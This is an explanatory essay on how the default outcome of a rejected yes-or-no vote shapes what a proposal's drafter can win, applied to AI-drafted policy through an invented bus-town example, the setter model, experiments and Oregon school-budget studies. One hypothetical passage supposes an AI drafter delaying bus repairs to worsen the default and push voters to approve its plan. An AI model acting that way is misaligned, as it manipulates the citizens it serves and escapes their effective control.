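# Choosing the default outcome when citizens reject an AI-drafted policy

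## What happens after a no vote, and why it matters who drafts

In a take-it-or-leave-it vote, citizens can approve or reject a proposal but cannot change it. Many referendums work this way, as do many local votes on school budgets, taxes and bonds. The result depends on what people think of the proposal, but also on two rules that get much less attention: who has the right to write it, and what happens if it fails. Economists and political scientists have studied these rules since the 1970s, for proposals written by people. Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft laws and regulations, and one might someday let an AI system write a policy and send it straight to the voters.

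### A town votes on its buses

In an invented town with a small bus network, the council has handed transport planning to an AI system, and under the town charter only that system may write the yearly transport plan. This year's plan keeps the main routes, drops two evening lines and charges every household an extra $90. Residents vote on it in May but cannot amend it to restore the evening lines. The local levy that pays for the current network ends on June 30, and only an approved plan can replace it, so if residents reject the plan, the buses stop on July 1.

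The AI system here is the *drafter*, meaning the person, body or AI with the sole right to write the proposal that citizens vote on. (Researchers usually write "setter" or "proposer.") The residents collectively hold a *veto*, the power to stop a proposal by rejecting it, so a majority can block the plan but a single resident can't. A council that disliked the evening cuts could negotiate changes and vote again the following week, but the residents can only accept or reject the plan. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) draws the same contrast for ballot measures in general. Most of them put a fixed text to a yes-or-no vote, so a popular idea can fail because its wording is slightly wrong, and its supporters may then wait years for another try.

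The *default* is the outcome that law or custom puts in place if the proposal fails; the literature also calls it the "reversion point." The *status quo* means conditions as they are today. People often treat the two as the same, as when they advise voting no to keep what you have, and that advice is often sound. For example, California Assembly member Maggy Krell planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026 that would bar AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Two-thirds of each house would have to approve it before it went to the voters. If voters rejected it, the constitution would stay as it is.

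In the town, the advice is wrong because the status quo is a working bus network and the default is no network at all. The default can also be better than the status quo. If the county had already agreed to take over the buses in July and add routes, residents who voted no would end up with better service than they have now.

The default can be hard to determine. The charter might not cover failed plans, in which case the outcome depends on custom. Perhaps the council has always found emergency money. Voters act on the default they expect, so a resident who trusts the council to find the money will vote as though the buses were safe, whatever the law provides. Timing also matters, since the town has about eight weeks to vote on another plan if the first fails in early May, but only a day if it fails on June 29.

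A default affects the result through the *pivotal voter*. Suppose 9,999 residents vote, so the plan needs 5,000 yeses, and they are lined up from the one who most prefers the plan to the default to the one who least does. The 5,000th person is the pivotal voter. Her vote matches the result, because everyone ahead of her votes yes if she does, and everyone behind her votes no if she does. When the dispute is over a single quantity, such as how much to spend on buses, the pivotal voter is often the person with the middle preference. A two-thirds rule would make the 6,666th person pivotal, and she would be harder to please.

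Suppose the pivotal voter likes today's bus network best, the AI's plan second and a town without buses least. If the bus levy lapses when a plan is rejected, she votes yes. If the charter instead extends the old levy for another year, and we assume for simplicity that she is still pivotal, she votes no, even though the plan and her preferences are the same. In the first case, newspapers would correctly report that a majority approved the plan, but the vote would show only that a majority preferred it to having no buses.

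The drafter may also be able to ask for more. A voter who will accept a $90 charge to keep the buses might accept $150. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal showed how to calculate the drafter's limit, using what researchers call the setter model.

### What AI drafting amounts to so far

Real AI drafting in 2025 and 2026 is more limited than the town's. Usually, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text on request) produces a first version, and officials check it.

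The United Arab Emirates has one of the most ambitious plans for drafting laws with AI. On April 14, 2025, its vice-president announced that AI would help write new laws and revise old ones, according to the law firm Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). The government wants to cut the time it takes to issue legislation by up to 70%. In November 2026 the system was still in development, according to *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a report in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan on a speech by Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general. She said the government hoped to open it the next year to federal and local bodies, lawmakers and legal specialists. The software is meant to connect legislation with court rulings, public services and public opinion, look for gaps in the law, and propose drafts for specialists to review.

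In a white paper launched in Davos in January 2026, Emirati officials described AI as an assistant to legislators, with humans deciding at every critical point, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). Ordinary residents have no veto at any of those points. The country is a federation of monarchies whose residents do not directly elect their legislators, as Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* points out.

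As far as is publicly known, the Department of Transportation has gone furthest in the United States toward drafting rules with AI. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from agency records and interviews with six staff members, that the department planned to write regulations with Google's model Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule, and that going from an idea to a draft ready for White House review should take 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to the meeting notes. At a demonstration the month before, the presenter had estimated that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. One person in the audience recalled that the sample document seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. The department had by then used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

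The department's own AI policy is more cautious. The version dated August 26, 2026 requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate any AI results that go into a final action document (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). The posted text still had "July XX" in place of an effective date. The public can comment on proposed federal rules but cannot vote them down, so here too officials hold the veto.

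Legislatures have adopted the tools more haphazardly. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stan (2026) wrote in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that congressional staff and outside groups now draft bills with the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT. An adviser to the House office that turns ideas into bills said its lawyers spend more time repairing AI drafts than writing the bills themselves would take. That is one anonymous person's estimate, and it may not hold for long as the models improve. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a water-meter replacement ordinance that ChatGPT had written for one of its members, the first enacted law known to have come from an AI, according to Schneier on Security. The member had not told his colleagues before they voted.

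An experiment at RAND, an American research institute, comes closer to the imaginary transport planner. RAND scientist John Hollywood described it in the institute's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025). The researchers gave a language model policy objectives, resource limits, and descriptions of "virtual stakeholders," simulated people with particular concerns. The model had each stakeholder criticize the current draft and suggest changes, kept the changes that improved the overall fit with the requirements, and repeated the process with the new draft. When the researchers tried this on a strategy for reducing violent crime, they got a more detailed draft, closer to the evidence, than when they simply asked for a strategy. Hollywood called the experiment a very small pilot and said its drafts were suited only to starting a discussion led by humans.

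The method is still relevant to votes, because a drafter who needs a majority wants to know what the majority will accept. RAND's stakeholders were fictional, but other researchers have tried to model real people. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes a project that used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train language models to predict individuals' political preferences. If such predictions became good enough, an AI drafter could work out roughly who the pivotal voter was and how much she would tolerate, which a human school board has to guess.

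No government is known to let an AI system put its own policy directly to the citizens. A small case could have gone unnoticed, since anyone can paste a chatbot's text into a ballot measure and, as Porto Alegre showed, need not mention it. The closest examples are a few research pilots that Lazar and Manuali review. In one from 2023, participants discussed a question online, a language model turned their least contested statements into draft policies, experts refined the drafts, and participants voted on them. No participant stood to lose a bus service by voting no, so the pilot can't show how people vote when a rejection would do harm.

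The evidence on defaults therefore comes from human drafters, above all from school boards that needed local voters to approve their budgets. It should apply to how people vote on an AI-drafted policy, because a voter compares the proposal with the default and picks one, whoever wrote the text. It is a weaker guide to what an AI drafter would try to get voters to approve. A school board has its own aims and blind spots, and its members have to live in the district. An AI system's aims depend on how its developers built it and on what its operators tell it to do.

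### What a veto protects

There is a reasonable case for not worrying much about any of this. Citizens already live under laws others wrote. Legislators rely on staff for the text, and lobbyists often supply bills that lawmakers adopt almost whole, as legal experts told NPR. On one influential view, authorship matters little as long as citizens can contest and reject what others write. The philosopher Philip Pettit has built a theory of democracy around that power to contest. AI Frontiers gives an everyday version of the idea: most people want to believe they can intervene when it matters, whether by voting officials out, forcing a change with a ballot measure or picketing. By this standard the town's residents are in control, because the AI only writes the plan and a majority can reject it.

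The veto does protect residents, because the AI cannot pass a plan that the pivotal voter thinks is worse than the default. But how much it protects them depends on the default. If a failed plan meant another year of the present buses, the outcome would be, in that voter's judgment, at least as good as what the town has now. With the levy about to lapse, a failed plan means no buses, and she would prefer many bad plans to that. Residents could also elect a new council or rewrite the charter, but those take months, and the buses stop on July 1.

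Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, which would keep the AI's plan off the ballot. That would not fix the default, because a human transport director with the same sole right to draft, and the same levy running out, would have the same power over the same voters. Nor would it help much if everyone could produce a rival plan in 20 minutes, as they probably now can, because the drafter's power in a vote like this comes from the exclusive right to put a text on the ballot.

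Even when people vote freely, choosing a plan over something worse is weak evidence that they want the plan, and a drafter may gain by leaving the alternative bad or making it worse. The town's levy may have an innocent explanation: an earlier council could have given it an end date so that residents would have to look at the buses again every few years, and the AI inherited the deadline. The case is harder when the drafter can influence the default. Suppose the charter did carry the old levy forward after a no vote, and the AI also scheduled repairs. If it put them off for a year, residents would weigh its next plan against a fleet that keeps breaking down, and more of them would vote yes, although nobody had changed the ballot or the charter.

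## How a worse default lets the drafter ask for more

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) built the setter model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* to describe votes on local spending, in which an official such as a school superintendent writes a budget and residents approve or reject it. They call the default the "status quo" or the "fall-back position," so a district whose schools are open can have a status quo of zero if rejecting the budget would leave it with no money.

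The decision concerns a single amount of spending. Each voter has a favorite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it, in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*, because a graph of how much she likes each amount has one peak. This is a reasonable assumption for a service she pays for through her own taxes, where too little money buys a poor service and too much costs more than the extra is worth to her. It fits less well for parents who could switch to private schools, because they might like a well-funded public school best, a closed one with low taxes second, and a mediocre one least.

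The law sets the default in advance, and the drafter cannot change it. The drafter knows every voter's preferences and proposes one amount. Each voter votes for the proposal or the default, whichever she prefers. Romer and Rosenthal assume that a voter who likes them equally votes yes, but this barely affects the result, since the drafter could win her over by asking for a dollar less. If at least half vote yes, the proposal takes effect. Otherwise the default does, and there is no second vote.

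If any resident could put a rival amount on the ballot, the town would usually end up with the median voter's favorite amount whatever the default was, because that amount would beat any other in a one-on-one vote.

### A voter who wants $100 and a drafter who wants $160

In the bus town, we can reduce the yearly plan to one number, spending per resident. The pivotal voter wants $100 and loses one point for every dollar above or below that, so she dislikes $90 and $110 equally. The drafter wants $160.

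Suppose the default is $60, which would make her lose 40 points. She will accept any proposal that makes her lose 40 points or less, so any amount from $60 to $140. That range is her *acceptance set*. The drafter proposes $140, the amount in the set closest to $160, which passes.

The top of the acceptance set is always as far above $100 as the default is below it. For a default *r* below 100, the highest amount she will accept is

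100 + (100 − *r*) = 200 − *r*.

A default of $90 therefore allows a budget of $110, a default of $60 allows $140, and a default of $40 allows the full $160. In each case the voter is as badly off as she would be under the default. With a default of $40, she loses 60 points either way, because the budget is either $60 too small or $60 too large. A budget of $100 would make her 60 points better off than the default, but nobody who wants $100 is allowed to propose it.

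| Default | Amounts the pivotal voter accepts | Result if the drafter wants $160 | Her loss under the default | Her loss under that result | Result if the drafter wants the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 to $200 | $160 | 100 | 60 | $200 |
| $40 | $40 to $160 | $160 | 60 | 60 | $160 |
| $60 | $60 to $140 | $140 | 40 | 40 | $140 |
| $90 | $90 to $110 | $110 | 10 | 10 | $110 |
| $130 | $70 to $130 | $130 | 30 | 30 | $130 |
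| $180 | $20 to $180 | $160 | 80 | 60 | $180 |

A drafter who wants a budget of $160 gains nothing more once the default falls below $40. With a default of zero, the voter would accept $200, but the drafter proposes only $160, so the voter ends up better off than if she had voted no. A drafter who wants the largest possible budget would propose $200. How much a drafter gains from a worse default therefore depends on the budget it wants.

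Defaults between $100 and $160 produce a stalemate. At $130, for instance, the voter would accept a cut but reject any increase, and the drafter won't propose a cut, so the budget stays at $130. Here the drafter acts as a gatekeeper, who can keep a popular change off the ballot. Above $160, both want to spend less, so the drafter proposes $160 and the voter accepts, though she would have preferred a larger cut. A drafter who wanted the largest possible budget would propose no cut.

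The same arithmetic applies to a drafter that wants to spend less than the public does, but this drafter benefits from a default that is higher than the public wants. Suppose it wants $40 and the default is $140. The voter will accept anything down to $60, so the drafter proposes $60 and wins.

Lowering the default by a dollar raises the largest budget that passes by a dollar if we assume that a dollar too much bothers the voter exactly as much as a dollar too little. If a dollar too much bothered her twice as much as a dollar too little, a default of $60 would get the drafter only $120. Romer and Rosenthal prove, without assuming that the two bother her equally, that when the default is below the median voter's favorite amount, lowering it further can never reduce the largest budget that passes.

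A voter who prefers a proposal of $120 to a default of $80 must have a favorite amount above $80, because otherwise she would like $120 even less than $80. She therefore likes $50 less than $80, and would also vote for $120 if the default were $50. Lowering the default keeps every yes vote and may turn some noes into yeses, so every proposal that would have passed before will still pass.

They prove a similar result for defaults that differ in quality rather than in dollars. If every voter likes one default at least as well as another, and some like it better, the drafter can never get more approved under the better default than under the worse one. The town's neglected bus fleet is an example of a worse default.

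### Why a tax without a vote can help voters

Romer and Rosenthal concluded from the model that most voters can be better off when officials may impose some tax without asking them, a result they called "seemingly perverse and paradoxical."

Suppose the town requires a vote on every dollar spent on buses. A failed vote then means no money for buses, so the default is zero, and a drafter who wants the largest budget can get $200. Now suppose the charter lets the council spend up to $70 per resident without a vote. The default becomes $70, and the most the drafter can get is $130. The pivotal voter loses 30 points instead of 100. If her neighbors also count each dollar equally, everyone whose favorite amount is below $165 prefers $130 to $200, as she does.

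The residents did better with a smaller veto because the larger one was too costly to use.

The allowance can also be too large. If the council could spend $130 without a vote, it would do so, and the voter would be just as badly off as with an allowance of $70. In this example the best default is the budget she wants, $100, because she will then accept no other. Whoever writes the default would have to know that figure in advance, and towns' needs change. The argument also depends on the drafter wanting more than the voters do. If the drafter wanted $100 too, a default of zero would do no harm, because the drafter would not use it to ask for more.

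Romer and Rosenthal concede that few officials care only about the size of their budget, but argue that people who run a public service usually believe in it and may also enjoy running a large one. The evidence is mixed even for schools. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) found that, among 544 New York districts, large ones acted more like budget-maximizers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

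### The old bridge and the moving pivot

So far the pivotal voter has been one person with fixed wishes. Romer and Rosenthal use the example of a bridge to show that the default can also change which voter is pivotal.

In their example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge with a new one funded by a special tax. It has to tear down the old bridge to build the new one. Three voters decide, and the department wants the most expensive bridge that two of them will approve.

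Suppose the old bridge is close to collapse, and the most that Ann would pay for a new one is $14 million, Ben $11 million and Cara $10.5 million. The most expensive bridge that can get two yes votes costs $11 million, so Ben is pivotal. If the old bridge were in better shape, all three limits would fall, but by different amounts, because a rising price puts some people off faster than others. The limits might then be $10 million for Ann, $9 million for Ben and $9.5 million for Cara. The department could get at most $9.5 million, and Cara would be pivotal, although nobody's opinion of new bridges had changed. In the paper's own example, the pivotal voter changes several times as the old bridge improves, until no new bridge can pass.

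A drafter therefore needs information on how much each voter dislikes the default and how quickly each voter's support falls as the plan gets larger, not just on which plan the middle voter prefers.

Romer and Rosenthal compare the result with an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the condition of the old one, which will be gone. But when the drafter has a monopoly on proposals, a worse old bridge leads to a more expensive new one. When the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a bridge so expensive that all three voters would prefer a cheaper one.

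They also see an advantage in the drafter's monopoly. When the old bridge is one of the options, open competition between proposals may never settle on an answer. One majority might prefer a $6 million bridge to a $5.4 million one, another might prefer the $5.4 million bridge to the old one, and a third might prefer the old one to the $6 million bridge. A single drafter and a single vote always produce a decision, which matters to a town that needs its buses running on July 1. Anyone who wants to take away the drafter's exclusive right to propose would need another way to guarantee a decision.

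### When the drafter has to guess

A drafter that knew exactly what voters would accept would win every vote narrowly, because it would always ask for the most that half of them would accept. Real drafters sometimes lose. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) covers 111 Oregon school districts, and voters in 42 of them rejected the first budget proposal for the 1971–72 school year.

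Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, added uncertain turnout to the model. The drafter knows how likely each citizen is to vote but not who will vote, so it can't be sure who the pivotal voter will be. It chooses the proposal that gives the largest budget on average, taking into account that a larger request is more likely to be defeated. If the rules allow several votes, it may start with a high request and lower it after each defeat.

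A simpler case shows the trade-off. Suppose the drafter knows only that the pivotal voter's favorite amount is between $80 and $120, with every value equally likely. The default is $60, so the most she will accept is between $100 and $180. If the drafter asks for $140, as it did when it knew she wanted $100, the proposal passes half the time and spending averages $100. If it asks for $120, the proposal passes three times in four and spending averages $105, the highest average any request can achieve.

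With a default of $80, the best request is still $120, but it passes only half the time. With a default of zero, the drafter requests $160, which the voter is certain to accept, because it would lose too much in a rejection to risk asking for more. A worse default makes voters willing to accept more, but it also gives the drafter more reason to be careful. The two effects can cancel out, as when lowering the default from $80 to $60 leaves the request unchanged and only raises its chance of passing. For this reason, Ladha and colleagues write that when turnout is uncertain, the theory does not determine whether a lower default raises or reduces proposals, as long as the default is enough to keep the service running. An empirical test that measured only the size of proposals could miss the effect of a lower default.

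Voters are better protected when the drafter doesn't know exactly what they want. If the drafter in this example could learn the pivotal voter's favorite amount before each vote, it would propose the most she would accept, and the proposal would always pass. With a default of $60, spending would average $140 rather than $105. An AI drafter that predicts individual preferences well could remove much of that protection without any change in the voting rules.

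Ignorance among voters has the opposite effect. Lupia (1992) modeled voters who are unsure what a proposal would do, and found conditions under which any degree of uncertainty leaves them with a choice between the status quo and the drafter's favorite policy. Intuitively, a drafter has little reason to make a concession that voters can't recognize. A 400-page transport plan might hide much of the difference between $140 and $160.

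### Voters who turn down a bad deal

In the model, a voter who would lose 40 points under the default votes for a plan that would take 39 from her. Many people would vote no, perhaps because they find the plan insulting or hope for a better one.

Experimenters have tested this by giving participants real money to divide. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested the economist William Niskanen's theory that a government bureau with sole control over proposals can impose on a passive legislature whatever the bureau likes best among the options the legislature prefers to the status quo. In their experiments, control of the agenda gave its holder bargaining power over a voting body, but not enough to impose its favorite. In later experiments with three-person committees, Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, found that simply adding a second bureau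 with the same functions did not adequately remedy the monopoly.

*Self-Interest, Inequality, and Entitlement in Majoritarian Decision-Making* (Diermeier and Gailmard, 2006) uses the design closest to the setter model. One player made a take-it-or-leave-it offer for dividing a fixed sum, and the group decided by majority vote. If the offer was rejected, each player received a payment that everyone knew in advance. The experiment varied the proposer's own payment. In theory this should not affect the offer, because a selfish proposer gives the others just enough to win their votes and keeps the rest. But proposers who would receive more after a rejection demanded more, and the other players were more willing to accept. Participants seemed to treat the default as a rough guide to what each person was entitled to. Neither selfishness nor a taste for equality explained the results well.

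*Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) reports a larger test with 240 students in Bilbao, Spain. Groups of three divided 100 tokens, worth €0.30 each. A randomly chosen student proposed a split, and the group voted on it, under majority rule in half the sessions and unanimity in the others. If the proposal failed, there was a one-in-three chance that the game ended and each player received a default payment. Otherwise the group tried again with a new randomly chosen proposer. The default payments were 20 tokens each in some games, 0, 20 and 40 in others, and 0, 0 and 60 in the rest. Unlike in the setter model, a student who voted no might get to write the next proposal, so she could reasonably hold out for more than her default payment. The researchers accounted for this when predicting what selfish players would do.

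In theory, a selfish proposer under majority rule with equal defaults should have kept 71 tokens, given 29 to one partner and left the third player with nothing. The most common proposal was 60, 40 and 0, and it passed 85% of the time. Proposers took advantage of their position, and most built the smallest majority they could, but they gave their partner more than they needed to.

Under unanimity, players often voted no even when it left them worse off. When the player with a default of 60 made the proposal, the other two, who had defaults of zero, should have accepted anything above 9 tokens. The most common proposal kept 70 for the proposer and gave them 15 each. Between 35% and 40% of them voted no, and the proposal passed only 30% of the time. Across the unanimity games, players with a default of zero who cast the only no vote lost a substantial amount on average by doing so.

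Offers also followed the defaults less closely than the theory predicts. In the unanimity games with defaults of 0, 20 and 40 tokens, the predicted offers to players with those defaults were 9, 29 and 49, and the average offers were 20, 29 and 42. Raising a player's default from 0 to 40 raised the average offer to her by 22 tokens instead of the predicted 40. If voters in a referendum behaved similarly, a worse default would still help the drafter, but by less than the amount calculated for the town.

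In these games, a higher default helped a player only when the proposer needed that player's vote. Under majority rule, when the two possible partners had different defaults, 85% of the proposals that sought only the smallest majority went to the one with the lower default, because she would accept less. When the defaults were 0, 0 and 60, the player with 60 earned an average of 28.5 tokens under majority rule, against 33.1 for each of the others. Under unanimity, that player averaged 58.7 and the others 12.3 each.

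The same could happen in the bus town, where residents without cars have the most to lose from a failed plan. A drafter could build its majority from them by offering each a little more than no service, and spend nothing on the neighborhoods where people would drive instead. Both groups might be poorly served, the riders because rejecting the plan would leave them with no bus, and the drivers because the plan could pass without their votes.

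In other experiments, too, proposers get less than the theory allows. In *Multilateral Bargaining with Proposer Selection Contest* (Kim and Kim, 2020), participants competed for the right to propose. The winners took a significantly smaller share than predicted, yet participants spent more on the contest than that share justified.

Suppose the pivotal voter in the $100 example is reluctant and says yes only if the plan leaves her at least 15 points better off than the default. The most she will accept falls from 200 − *r* to 185 − *r*. With a default of $60 the drafter gets $125 instead of $140, and with a default of $40 it gets $145 instead of $160. Her reluctance saves the town $15 either way, but lowering the default by $20 still gets the drafter $20 more.

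The size of that margin in a real election is hard to estimate from groups of three students. With only three voters, a single no often decides the outcome, and the student who casts it loses money. In a town of 9,999 voters, one person's no almost never changes the result, so she can vote out of anger with almost no effect on what she gets. That could make electorates more willing than the students to reject a proposal. But a parent who thinks the schools might close has much more at stake than students risking a few euros, and may be less willing to vote no. Players dividing 100 tokens can also easily see what an equal share would be, while a resident reading a bus budget of $140 has no such benchmark and may not realize that the drafter would have settled for $100 if the default had been better.

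## What school-budget votes show

Students who divide tokens in a laboratory risk only a few euros each. To study people with more to lose, researchers have relied mostly on Oregon, where school districts spent decades asking residents to approve their budgets. The rules were much like those in the setter model, and the law fixed the default in advance.

### A default dating from 1916

Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure Nos. 320-321, Tax and County Indebtedness Limitations Initiative (1916)* records that in 1916 Oregon's voters limited tax levies to the previous year's total plus 6%. For school districts, the limit came to work as a "tax base," an amount that a district could collect every year without a vote and that could grow by 6% a year. To collect more, a district needed a majority vote. If the vote failed, the default was its tax base plus state aid.

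Many tax bases fell far behind what schools cost. If a district's costs rose 9% a year because of inflation or rising enrollment, a base growing at 6% would lose about a quarter of its value relative to those costs within ten years. The district that ran the high schools in Gresham, near Portland, was still using a base set in 1955 when it asked voters for a new one in 1989. Of the state's 303 districts, 100 had no base at all and had to ask for a levy every year, according to Mathis (1989), in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*.

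This untidy history lets researchers compare districts with similar incomes and numbers of children but very different defaults. They also know that no superintendent could change the default between writing a budget and holding the vote.

The comparison is still weaker than one between districts assigned their defaults at random. A district could ask its voters for a larger base, so a low base might mean that residents had rejected increases for years or that the board had chosen not to ask. Residents who kept rejecting increases would also vote for smaller budgets, which would make the effect of a low default harder to see. A fast-growing suburb could instead make the effect look larger than it is. Its base has to cover more children every year, so its default per pupil is low, but it may also have many young parents who would spend a lot on schools whatever the default was.

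### What 111 districts asked for

Ladha and colleagues studied the budgets that 111 Oregon districts proposed for the 1971–72 school year. They tried to explain each district's proposed spending per pupil from family income, what an extra dollar of school spending cost a household, pupils per family, and the default. If districts proposed what the median voter wanted, the default would make no difference once the other three factors were accounted for.

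On average, the districts proposed to spend $957 per pupil. If voters rejected the budget, the districts would have had about half of that, $258 in local money and $229 in state aid.

The researchers assumed that a district could not open its schools below some level of funding, and they estimated that level from the data at $211 per pupil. The standard error was about $39, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from about $135 to $285. Districts just below the threshold proposed 14.3% more than districts just above it, or roughly $100 more per pupil. The researchers modeled every default below the threshold as equally threatening, reasoning that a school that can't open on $200 per pupil can't open on $50 either.

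In some Oregon districts, schools closed for several months after voters rejected the budget. Such closures were rare, as the setter model predicts. A drafter who wants money has no reason to ask for more than voters will approve, so schools close only when the drafter misjudges the voters.

Above the threshold, the Oregon estimates show proposals rising with the default, whereas in the bus town each dollar added to a low default took a dollar off the drafter's request. A default twice as high as the threshold went with proposals about 14% higher than those of districts just above it. That increase is large enough that a district with a default of around $430 asked for about as much as one that faced closure. The estimate behind the 14% figure is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is probably not just noise.

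Uncertainty could explain this result, since a drafter with a comfortable default can risk a large request. Districts with generous tax bases may also have had them because their residents liked to spend money on schools. Either way, these data give good reason to think that a default that closes the schools helps the drafter, but much less reason to think that every dollar cut from the default does.

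### Voters who overlooked state aid

The $211 threshold applies to the default as voters perceived it, and they seem to have perceived it badly. Ladha and colleagues used a model to estimate that voters failed to notice 97.5% of state aid. The researchers could rule out that voters knew about all of the aid, but not that voters acted as if it did not exist.

If that is right, the drafter gained in two ways. Voters judged a budget by its local part, so all the state aid went into extra spending rather than lower local taxes, which raised proposals by roughly 30%. Voters also ignored the aid when they imagined what a rejection would do. Average aid alone was more than $211 per pupil, so under the model nearly every district could have opened its schools after a no vote. In many of them, residents voted as though the schools would close, which allowed the district to ask for the further 14%.

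However, the researchers inferred what voters knew from spending, without asking them. They also assumed that residents overlooked the same share of state aid when judging the default as when judging the budget, but residents may have counted the aid when judging the default. A threshold of $211 is only 22% of the average proposed budget, which seems very little to run a school on. Adding the average state aid gives $440, or 46%, which is more plausible. Residents who knew about the aid and thought their schools needed about $440 per pupil to open would have produced similar data. The extra spending might not reflect ignorance either. Economists have often found that a grant to a local government raises its spending by about the full amount, and voter ignorance is only one of their explanations.

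Evidence from the next decade also points the other way. In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) studied Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. They found that large districts used state aid to replace local property taxes almost dollar for dollar, so taxpayers got nearly all the benefit. Voters may have learned more about school finance after a decade of fights over it, or the 1971 pattern may never have depended much on what they knew.

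A drafter often knows more than the voters about what will follow a rejection. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) analyzes a version of the setter model in which only the drafter is sure of the default. Voters can then learn something about the default from the proposal, and a clever drafter takes this into account when choosing what to propose. A school superintendent knew the district's accounts better than the residents did. An AI system that drafted a town's budget from the town's accounts would have the same advantage, unless the town published the default in a form that people could understand.

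### Proposing the same budget again

Unlike in the simplest setter model, an Oregon district that lost a vote could try again, and the law allowed up to six elections on the 1971–72 budget. The default did not change between attempts. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget on the first try, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth.

The theory suggests a drafter should start high and come down after each defeat. Ladha and colleagues found little sign of this. After losing the first vote, 16 of the 42 districts proposed exactly the same budget, and three asked for slightly more. The other 23 asked for less, but only 10 cut the budget by more than 2%. The average request fell from $985 per pupil to $973.

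Asking for $50 per pupil too much would lower the yes vote in an average district from 53.5% to 44.6%, the researchers estimate. Districts guessed quite well, with a typical error of only about $40. But when they guessed wrong, they mostly waited for voters to change their minds instead of cutting the budget.

Many voters did eventually accept a budget. In a Michigan school district studied by the economist Daniel Rubinfeld, voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one. The main difference was that more women with school-age children voted the second time. In Oregon, too, turnout tended to be higher in the election that finally passed a budget. In some districts the number of no votes fell even though many more people voted, which suggests that some residents changed their minds as a possible school closure approached.

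These results are weak evidence because they come from 42 districts, only 17 of which voted a third time. The researchers say they did not deal successfully with how drafters behave over a series of votes. Their estimate of how much drafters learned from a defeat was no larger than its standard error, so the true effect could easily be zero.

Oregon officials later described something closer to bargaining. In May 1984 voters approved only 15 of 105 levies, according to Education Week's *Grades Are Skewed* (1984). Jan Ryan, the state's assistant superintendent, said that residents tended to vote no the first time, which forced districts to trim their budgets before the next ballot. If so, many residents knew they were not facing a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They could vote no in May without losing anything and might save some money, but a no vote in September could close the schools.

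Oregon voters seem to have wanted to keep these extra levy elections, or at least didn't mind them. In May 1977 they rejected, by 69% to 31%, a proposal to limit districts to two levy elections a year unless residents petitioned for more (Ballotpedia, *Oregon Measure 1, Elections for School District Levies Amendment (May 1977)*).

### Large districts push harder

A low default is useful only to a drafter that wants more than the voters do. Some evidence suggests that this describes large school districts better than small ones. Stevens and Mason found that from 1981 to 1986, large Oregon districts relied on inadequate tax bases and the implied threat of closing schools to get more spending than the median voter wanted. They calculated what the median voter wanted from each district's characteristics, so the finding is only as good as that calculation, but it comes from a different decade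 and research team than the 1971 results.

*Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* found the same difference between large and small districts in New York in the 1975–76 school year. Every district outside the cities had to hold at least one budget vote, and 142 of the 544 lost the first one. A loss there was less drastic than in much of Oregon, since a district without an approved budget could usually run on a reduced "contingency" budget.

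The New York researchers used the votes to judge whether a district was proposing more than its residents wanted. If a budget is higher than the district's income and tax costs would predict, and fewer people than usual vote yes, the drafter has probably asked for too much. If an equally high budget passes easily, residents probably like spending on schools. Spending data alone could not distinguish the two cases.

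The analysis also had to account for state aid. New York paid a share of each dollar a district spent, from about 30% in rich districts to about 90% in poor ones, but only up to $1,200 per pupil. Local taxpayers paid for all spending above that limit. Not surprisingly, 95 of the 544 districts spent within $50 of it. An analysis that ignored the formula might have attributed the subsidy's effect on spending to superintendents' ambitions.

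The researchers used a district's enrollment as a proxy for its officials' ambition, and acknowledged that it might reflect other things. Residents of large districts may want different schools from residents of small ones, or their opinions may vary more. The study is therefore good evidence that the drafter's aims matter, but weaker evidence about the default, because it was not designed to compare defaults.

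### The safety net of 1987

All these studies compare different districts at about the same time, so the districts may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. In 1987 Oregon changed the default for the whole state, which allowed a better test.

On May 19, 1987, Oregon voters approved a constitutional amendment by 56% to 44%, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. The amendment let a school district collect property taxes up to the last amount its voters had approved, even if they rejected a new levy. If that was not enough, the district had to adjust its budget. Oregonians called this the "safety net."

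Before 1987, the default was often zero or very low. From 1987 through 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. In the best study of this change, *The twilight of the setter?* (2017), Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that the new default sharply limited districts' ability to use the threat of rejection to win approval for relatively large budgets.

This is the strongest evidence that a worse default helps the drafter. It compares the same districts before and after their default rose, and they kept their exclusive right to propose. The result is therefore hard to attribute to unusual features of districts with low defaults.

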